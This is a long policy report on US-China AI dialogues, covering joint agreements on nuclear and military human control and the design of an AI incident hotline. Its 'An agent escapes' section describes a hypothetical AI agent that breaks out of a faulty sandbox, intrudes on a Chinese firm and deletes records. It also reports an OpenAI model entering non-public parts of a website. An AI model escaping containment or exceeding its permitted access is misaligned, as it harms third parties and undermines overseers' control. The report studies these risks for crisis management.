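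Participants in the US-China Track II dialogue on AI are closer to defence policy than most IDAIS signatories. The Chinese team in 2024 included two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends its list of members with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". By the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two teams together had nearly 40 members, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

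By April 2024 the teams had agreed that humans must control and take responsibility for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that weapons using AI should operate under appropriate human oversight and in line with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes these agreements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle about nuclear weapons.

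Much of the teams' other work has been on vocabulary. The Tsinghua side proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Brookings side 42, and they worked out joint interpretations of 25. At their ninth round, in February 2024, they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government had published and did not try to write shared ones.

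Comparing official definitions could prevent a serious mistake, though it is slow and may seem a small result for several years of meetings. If one government promised never to deploy autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that no human could switch off, the other government might think the promise covered many more weapons. Comparing the definitions would reveal the difference before anyone relied on the promise.

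The nuclear understanding also has a gap. Qi Haotian, a member of the Tsinghua team, points out in a June 2026 collection that AI can be involved at many stages before anybody decides to launch. For example, one AI system might mistake a flock of birds for missiles, and another might recommend a response. A human would then make the final decision with bad information and very little time, which technically wouldn't break the two teams' agreement.

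In the same collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests ways to build on the nuclear principle. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes dividing the process into steps, identifying the risks of each and then looking for red lines that both countries could accept. Sun would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control.

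The June 2026 collection contains only the Tsinghua team's views, so it doesn't show what the Americans would accept, but it helps explain why some agreements are difficult. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and reason across many fields. The Beijing and Venice meetings focused on AGI. Chinese officials may have found the scientists' concerns reasonable but had no existing policy for addressing them.

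Participants give a mixed account of the talks' progress. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions "progressed haltingly" between 2019 and 2024. Ryan Hass said in the 2026 Brookings interview from Geneva that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden progress. R. David Edelman argued that serving officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion on one subject, so outsiders can develop ideas that a government is free to ignore. Edelman's argument is plausible, though he and Hass both have an obvious reason to think well of the talks.

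American and Chinese experts with close government ties also met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the government talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes their discussions as going deeper than the official meeting.

### Biosecurity

The most practical text comes from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which both have long experience of arms control. After a series of unofficial talks, they published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* in February 2026. It sets out seven priorities meant to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing biology.

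One priority is mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. Scientists can order genetic sequences from companies and receive them by post. To screen an order, the company checks whether the sequence could be part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A terrorist might use an AI model to find out which sequence to order, but screening could still stop the delivery. Two months later, the London scientists also asked for mandatory screening.

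It is a good subject for rivals to discuss because neither country has to reveal anything about its AI models. The two countries also have a practical reason to cooperate, because a terrorist could order elsewhere if only American companies screened their customers. However, the NTI and CACDA text calls for requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which would allow one country to adopt much weaker checks than the other.

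NTI and CACDA also agreed that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. The rule is much easier to apply than the Beijing red lines, because the only question is whether someone has made one. It is also easier to accept, since no company currently earns money from mirror life.

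NTI and CACDA each signed as an institution, through one senior representative. This gives the text more weight than individual signatures would, because an institution can be expected to keep working on what it has signed. But neither makes DNA or trains frontier models, so carrying out the recommendations will require laws or action by companies.

### The AI companies in Geneva

Talks that include companies could have quicker results, because company leaders can change how they build models without waiting for a law. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings.

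The participants do not appear to have published a joint statement. Secrecy probably made it easier for the companies to attend, since their staff could discuss risks without seeming to make promises to a rival country, but it also means outsiders can't judge what the meetings achieved. The IDAIS statements are public, but few of the signatories run a company that would have to comply with them.

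### What makes a meeting useful or harmful?

The 2023 guide for organisers addresses this question using handbooks about unofficial diplomacy and three earlier cases. The most relevant case was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. The other two were the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering and a set of workshops on AI ethics for participants from Eastern and Western countries.

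Guest and colleagues recommend that participants investigate a problem together instead of negotiating. Technical questions suit this because they more often have a right answer. They also recommend that participants be free to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it, and that participants understand how little influence some of the others have at home. Otherwise, if a company researcher supports a safety measure that the company then ignores, Chinese participants might conclude that the researcher was lying.

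Funding and location can affect a meeting's reputation. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. The guide therefore recommends non-partisan funders and neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. Brookings and CISS have followed the advice on location, but the scientists have met twice in China and twice in Britain, perhaps because it is easier to get senior Chinese officials to attend meetings in Beijing.

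The guide also describes three ways in which meetings could do harm:

- People who hear how dangerous AI might become also hear how powerful it might become. They could go home wanting their own country to build it faster.
- Participants may lose influence. Some observers could see an American scientist who meets Chinese colleagues as disloyal, and then discount that scientist's warnings about AI.
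- Technical discussions could help the other side to build more capable models.

To limit the first danger, Guest and colleagues suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, which tend to make people think about winning. Brookings and CISS have spent most of their talks on those uses. Both approaches may suit the people involved, since machine-learning researchers can avoid the subject, while retired officers are qualified mainly to discuss it.

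The guide is sensible, but the evidence behind it is limited. The guide says its writers had little experience of AI safety dialogues, and no one has compared similar meetings run in different ways. It is also not an independent endorsement of IDAIS, because its co-author Fynn Heide signed the Oxford statement and co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

### Do the participants already agree with one another?

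Sceptics can fairly object that IDAIS gathers people already worried about AI, then presents their agreement as a result of the talks. The signatures partly support this objection. Seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, the law and governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement.

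This is partly deliberate. The guide recommends choosing participants who want to solve the problem and will engage constructively. A meeting with committed opponents of AI regulation might have been more representative, but it would probably have produced a very vague statement or none at all. As a result, the statements are weak evidence of what most Chinese or American AI researchers believe.

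The objection applies less to the security experts. The guide also suggests inviting people with differing views of the other country, which are separate from their views on AI. Former Pentagon officials and retired Chinese colonels don't start out as allies, and the Brookings and CISS teams worked from separate official definitions even for basic terms. Their agreement on nuclear weapons is narrow, but they had to overcome more differences to reach it.

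Even an agreement among like-minded people can be informative if they have to give something up to sign it. In the first game described earlier, a country should be cautious only if it thinks the chance of its rival being cautious is above two-thirds. Suppose American officials put that chance at 50%. They believe that a cautious Chinese government would let its scientists sign a safety statement 90% of the time, and that one that is racing would do so 60% of the time because it gives up little by allowing it. After seeing the signatures, they should raise their estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, which is still below two-thirds and so isn't enough to change what they do.

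If a government racing to build AI would allow the signatures only 30% of the time, the estimate rises to 75%, and caution becomes the better choice. Who signs therefore matters more than how many sign. A professor who has warned about AI for ten years gives up very little by signing another warning. But in Beijing, Zhipu's chief executive signed a text that would require the government to register his own company's largest training runs.

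## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had announced three agreements on AI in matching terms. They agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will set up a channel for AI incidents. Bessent has described a fourth agreement, that a human must be involved in any major military action, but the Chinese readout contains only a broader remark by Xi.

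None of these agreements has a joint text. The next best evidence is matching readouts from the two governments, because each has told its own public the same thing and would find it awkward to deny later. A remark by one official is weaker evidence, even if the official is senior and travelled with the president.

| Meeting | Reported agreement on AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None, beyond an interest in further talks | Separate readouts |
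| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Matching readouts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese announcement; interviews with Trump and Bessent |
| New York, September 2026 | None, but a first exchange took place | Chinese and American officials' remarks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Two nearly identical texts |
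| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human takes part in any major military action | Bessent's remark |

### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

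Yang's department does not usually negotiate technical questions about AI, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The newsletter concludes that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for AI risks. This is plausible, but the choice of Yang is only modest evidence for it, because a foreign ministry might put its America department in charge of any new talks with Washington.

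The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Their readout gave no examples, though Geopolitechs suspects they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, particularly those on chips.

They also disagreed about who should make international rules. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The Americans did not endorse that and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than "rules" or "standards".

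Still, the American government called the meeting "candid and constructive," the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive," and both showed interest in continuing the talks.

These disagreements probably explain why there was no joint text. The two governments would have had to agree on whether a paragraph on misuse should cover what governments do to their own citizens, and whether one on international rules should mention the UN. Chinese officials also had little reason to sign a text that ignored the chip restrictions, and American officials had little reason to sign one that criticised the restrictions. The missing text was not much of a failure, because two governments meeting on a subject for the first time often publish nothing together. The 28 months without a second meeting were a bigger problem.

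### Lima, November 2024

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024. AI risk was one of five areas of cooperation that the leaders reviewed, alongside drugs, military communication, climate change and exchanges between their citizens, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government also reported this. Geopolitechs calls this the first time that the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes. The leaders asked only for prudent and responsible development of AI for other military uses.

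American officials had wanted a statement like this for some time. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would make such decisions.

The two governments gave up little by making the promise, because no nuclear power has said that it wants a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They also agreed on no procedure for checking that the promise is kept. A Chinese general who suspected that the Americans had automated part of their launch system would have only their word that they had not, and an American general with the same suspicion about China would be in the same position.

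The leaders also did not define human control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker still had to act, but they would have relied on sensors to detect the attack. The two governments could disagree about whether humans controlled such a system.

Even so, the Lima meeting produced the clearest US–China commitment on military AI to date. It covers one decision, both governments reported it, and officials in either country can quote it to their counterparts.

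### From Lima to Beijing

The Trump administration showed little interest in the AI talks for more than a year after Trump returned to office in January 2025, though many people had expected him to revive them. Geopolitechs reports that the two governments negotiated mainly about chips and computing power.

Bessent hinted at what had changed when he told CNBC in May 2026 that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. In the same answer, he described Anthropic's Mythos as a sudden jump in ability and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. Mythos could help criminals hack into banks, which gave the treasury secretary a direct reason to care about AI safety, though the administration may also have wanted another success to announce from a summit.

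The two governments confirmed the new talks in different ways. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold them. The aims he gave were very general. Xinhua reported him as saying that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of "human civilization" and the international community.

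The American side was more specific about the purpose but less formal about the agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, the White House had not formally announced the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs.

Trump and Bessent did discuss it in interviews, but Bessent sounded more certain. Trump told Fox News "That could be" when discussing guardrails, while Bessent said the two countries were going to set up the protocol against misuse.

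Bessent also said that everything the American companies had done with their own government so far had been voluntary. If so, a protocol could describe good practice, but the companies would not have to follow it unless they agreed to or new rules required it.

The governments had therefore agreed to talk but had not publicly agreed what to discuss. After the visit, Stanford's DigiChina project consulted specialists, who analysed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

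### New York, September 2026

The governments resumed their AI talks during tariff negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York for the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit.

He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) leaves the trade consultations out of its headline, which could suggest that the two sides had not already held talks on AI in Geneva.

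The spokesman reported "multiple points of consensus" on trade, including tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. He said nothing about AI except that the dialogue had taken place. Officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

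Holding AI talks inside trade talks means that a quarrel over tariffs could stop both. But it may also help the AI talks continue, because the trade negotiators had reached their eighth round and had strong reasons to keep meeting. The Geneva talks on AI had no regular schedule and lapsed after one meeting.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the AI agreement late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are similar enough to compare phrase by phrase.

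| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

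The sentences follow the same order and share most of their words, so officials almost certainly negotiated them together before publishing them separately. The result is very close to a joint text, and is much stronger evidence of agreement than anything from Beijing in May.

Most of the differences are small. "SI" and "AI" mean the same technology here. Unlike "in November", "by November" would allow a meeting in October.

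The difference in status may matter slightly more, because the American wording suggests a dialogue that already exists, while the Chinese wording could describe one that the governments still have to set up. But both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments count New York as the first. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the end of the visit, likewise dates the "next round" to November.

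The agreement is also very short. It names no officials to lead the dialogue, sets no agenda beyond risks and benefits, and contains no requests or requirements for companies. The governments agreed to create an incident channel, but that does not mean a working one exists.

Both governments also reported progress on military crisis communications. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum of understanding on this, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but if one country's AI-controlled drone crashed into the other's warship, officers might well use the military line before anyone identified the crash as an AI incident.

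Trump and Xi talked about AI differently during the visit. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's view that AI must develop under human control. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says*, 2026). After the visit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Both governments could therefore support the dialogue without presenting it as a limit on their AI industries.

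### What Bessent promised before Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Neither subject appears in the September agreement. Both may have come up in private, but in public they were only American expectations.

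The Chinese account of the speech was less detailed. Shi and Liu (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but they did not mention testing before release. The article was a short report on a gala dinner, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing objects to the idea.

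The speech also suggests that the dialogue was not fully running. Bessent said that the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He described the incident channel as still being set up, more than six weeks after the two countries had agreed to it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

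On 19 November Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen for an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the meeting with Trump, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks.

Trump was rejecting worldwide rules, while Xi was asking for coordination between two countries. A president could easily refuse worldwide rules and still accept that coordination, which is roughly what Trump had done in September. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two positions as contrasting approaches, and they do differ in tone.

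The harder question is what Trump and Xi agreed about armed forces. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent described the agreement in three ways, which would prohibit different things:

- **Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.** This is the broadest version. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile might break it, unless switching the gun on counts as being involved.
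- **AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".** The ship's gun would probably be acceptable. An AI system that chose an airbase and attacked it without asking anyone would not be.
- **Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.** This is the narrowest version. A commander could approve an invasion and then let AI pick thousands of targets.

The first version would go well beyond the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, which called for appropriate human judgement but did not require a person to approve every use of force. It would also be a large step for China, which in September 2024 declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. Bessent probably meant one of the narrower versions, but he did not say which. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement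 would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Chinese readout gives Bessent's account little support. Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it attributed the remark about human control to Xi alone, as did its Russian-language report. Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier, so the remark isn't evidence of anything new in Shenzhen.

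Bessent is a reasonably good witness, because he went to Shenzhen with Trump and spoke the day after the meeting. But he had a reason to emphasise the agreement. He presented it as one of the trip's major achievements, while on trade, his main subject, he described a "robust discussion" without giving any specific results. He may also have used military terms imprecisely, since a treasury secretary doesn't run the armed forces.

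The AsiaOne report cites no joint text and no Chinese confirmation of the military point. Beijing might not correct Bessent even if it had agreed to nothing, because a Chinese spokesman who denied the agreement would appear to be defending wars that machines start by themselves.

On present evidence, Trump and Xi probably discussed human control of military AI and found no disagreement worth mentioning, which is less than a commitment. In Lima, by contrast, both governments reported the same narrow promise about nuclear weapons.

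### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Caixin still listed it as upcoming five days after the Shenzhen meeting, although an official could count that meeting as the exchange because it touched on AI.

Officials may have met quietly in the last week of November, or the exchange may have been delayed until December. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself, but the Geneva talks also ended with both sides saying they wanted to continue, so a missed date is a reason for some concern.

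Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit at his golf club near Miami. The main topic appears to be trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a tariff truce that they extended in September by only two months.

AI could still come up in their conversation or in the action plan they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. In Miami, the governments could settle the doubt about military AI with one sentence in both readouts, as they did for nuclear weapons when Biden and Xi met in Lima.

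## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another quickly about a serious event involving an AI system. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create one, but by early December neither had announced that the channel was running. The Chinese readout that Xinhua published after the Shenzhen meeting in November doesn't mention it.

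A working channel would need at least five parts:

- a threshold, so that officials know which events to report;
- an office in each country with staff on duty at all hours;
- a message format, so that a tired official doesn't have to work out what a warning should contain;
- rules on what the sender may keep secret;
- an agreed first response, so that the sender knows what will happen after the warning arrives.

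The only public detail about how the channel would work is a rough American proposal for which incidents it would cover. The United States wanted to include AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning.

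Officials may have settled more in private. But AI companies would have to supply most of the facts, and a secret threshold would make it hard for them to know what to report.

The September talks seem to have left little time for details. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the China–US AI dialogue discuss in November?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said this was why the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The article lists several open questions, including which incidents to report, how fast, and what to do if a government fails to report one.

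Christopher LaRoche raised a similar problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes' summary, he argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026), the Center for American Progress also called for a way to define urgent safety concerns. The gap is probably real, since a Chinese state-linked account and Western analysts identified it independently.

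### Which events would count?

The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published provisional recommendations in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* after the Beijing summit in May 2026. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and which endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, don't count.

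This definition would leave out some events that could cause a crisis. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a website for Australian health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government database instead, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected spying. But IAPS's definition probably wouldn't cover such an incident, because nobody's life or property would have been in danger.

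The threshold should therefore depend partly on how an event would look to the other country. The two governments could simply add a requirement to report any unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other country's government, military or essential services, even if it did no damage.

Elmgren and Koh would also use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that investigators have traced to a state. This is sensible for the sender, which knows whether it ordered an attack, but the receiver usually doesn't know during the first few hours, when the channel matters most.

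The IAPS channel would be voluntary, while Yuyuan Tantian wants some form of constraint on a government that doesn't report. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the agreed channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. A penalty would be hard to apply because the victim would first have to prove that the other government knew about the incident. Voluntary reporting is easier to start with, but it lets each government stay silent when a report would be embarrassing.

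### Who would send the warning?

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the major American developers before release. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts.

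The State Department has relevant experience because it hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up one centre each, and the centres exchange short, formatted notifications about arms control at any hour. Officials could write a similar form for AI incidents by borrowing from existing catalogues, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

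Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that a government knows when it has moved its own missiles, but it may not know about an AI incident, because private companies build and run frontier AI. Al-Sayed says that several recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them, some of them months late. Even a well-staffed and well-equipped office in Washington could therefore have nothing to send if companies had not reported an incident.

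In September IAPS proposed a permanent forum to support the channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives would join some of the subgroups. Their participation would help with the problem Al-Sayed identified, but the US government would still need a way to make companies report quickly.

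### An agent escapes

Suppose an American company is testing whether a new AI agent can break into a simulated power company's network. It has turned off the agent's safeguards and put it in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. Something similar seems to have preceded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026), written by a fierce critic of AI companies, blames that incident on removed safeguards and a faulty sandbox.

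In this hypothetical case, the agent escapes and attacks a real company in China. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington.

| Hours after escape | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 p.m. on Friday in Washington. The agent finds a fault in the sandbox and reaches the internet. Nobody notices. | 9 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Nothing has happened yet. |
| 2 | The test appears normal. | The agent uses a stolen password to enter a firm that maintains software for power stations. |
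| 4 | An engineer notices strange traffic and stops the agent. | Security staff find that an intruder using American servers has copied network plans and deleted records. |
| 6 | Engineers read the agent's logs while lawyers discuss whom to tell. | The firm informs the regulator, which informs the security services. |
| 7 | The company calls CAISI, which calls the State Department. | Officials discuss disconnecting some power stations and whether to retaliate. |
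| 8 | The State Department sends a first warning. | A duty officer acknowledges it and passes it on. |
| 12 | A second message lists the machines that the agent entered. | Engineers check the list against their own records. |

When the State Department sends its first warning, it knows when the agent escaped, when the company stopped it and which addresses it contacted, but not whether the agent left behind programs that are still running.

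American officials also have reasons to say very little. The agent may have used a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and Chinese hackers could use it against American networks. A full account would reveal how capable the model is and how the company's security failed, which would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The company might also worry about lawsuits.

A first warning could leave most of this out. It might say that an AI agent escaped from a test, give the times and addresses, state whether the agent is still running, and name an engineer the Chinese side can call. It wouldn't need to name the model or explain its methods. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed a similar approach at an October event, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some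 of it already public, before negotiating detailed disclosure rules.

The software flaw is harder to leave out, because the Chinese firm can't protect itself without knowing about it. The Americans could tell the firm which program to disconnect without explaining what is wrong with it, but a good engineer would then know where to look for the flaw.

To officials in Beijing, the event looks a lot like preparation for war. Someone using American servers has broken into the network of a firm that maintains software for power stations, copied network plans and tried to hide. American officials have accused Chinese state hackers of similar intrusions into American infrastructure, so Chinese officials could easily assume the Americans were doing the same. They could also suspect criminals who had rented American servers.

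The list of machines is better evidence of an accident than an assurance alone, because an attacker would lose access to those machines by sending it. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 50%, and think the Americans would send an accurate list 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after an attack. When the list arrives and matches their own records, their estimate of the chance of an accident rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

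If no list arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. A channel can therefore make things worse when the sender's government doesn't know about the incident. If the company hid the escape or failed to notice it, the State Department would say nothing, and Chinese officials would take its silence as a sign of guilt. How quickly companies report to their own government may matter as much as the channel between the governments.

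The two governments could agree on a modest first response to a warning about an AI incident. The government receiving the warning would acknowledge it within an hour, preserve its own records and let engineers from both countries talk before it retaliated. The government sending the warning would stop the AI system involved and keep someone available to answer questions. Neither government is likely to promise to believe the other's explanation, but they might agree to delay retaliation for a few hours.

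This timetable would be far too slow for the most dangerous cases. American and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, and also wanted red lines around nuclear systems and human control over serious cyberattacks, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports. Those other measures matter more for nuclear systems, because a hotline can't help until the sender has noticed the problem.

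### False alarms and deception

With a low threshold, the offices might exchange 200 warnings a year, only two of which mattered, and duty officers would soon learn that nearly all of them could wait until morning. With a high threshold, the offices would see few false alarms but would miss cases like the Australian one and get little practice.

Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, based on the distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. This is reasonable because routine notices could wait for a weekday, while urgent ones would reach someone even at night. The tiers would also give the offices regular work, so they wouldn't be using the procedure for the first time in an emergency.

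A government could also abuse the channel. The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American military and intelligence officials feared new crisis lines with China could be used for attack or deception. A government caught spying could blame a runaway AI agent. Or a government could send a vague warning and ask which systems were affected, to find out what the other side had detected.

The second trick is fairly easy to prevent if the receiver has to acknowledge a warning but doesn't have to answer questions. Sending only plain text between computers used for nothing else would make it harder to attack the receiver through the channel. False excuses are harder to stop, but governments already make them without a special channel. A government that regularly blamed runaway agents would also look incapable of controlling its own AI companies.

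The equipment needs protection too. *Call Me Maybe*, a hotline study written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, finds that existing lines may fail in the conflicts they are supposed to control, for example because of cyber operations. An AI incident that damaged communications networks could cause the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is developing CATALINK, a more resilient system for international crises in general.

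### Would anyone answer?

The hotline proposed in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published three weeks after the Geneva talks on AI, is modelled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the hotline to an American paper of December 1962 about the danger of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication.

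The hotline carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. One early use closely resembles an AI incident warning. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet officers could otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

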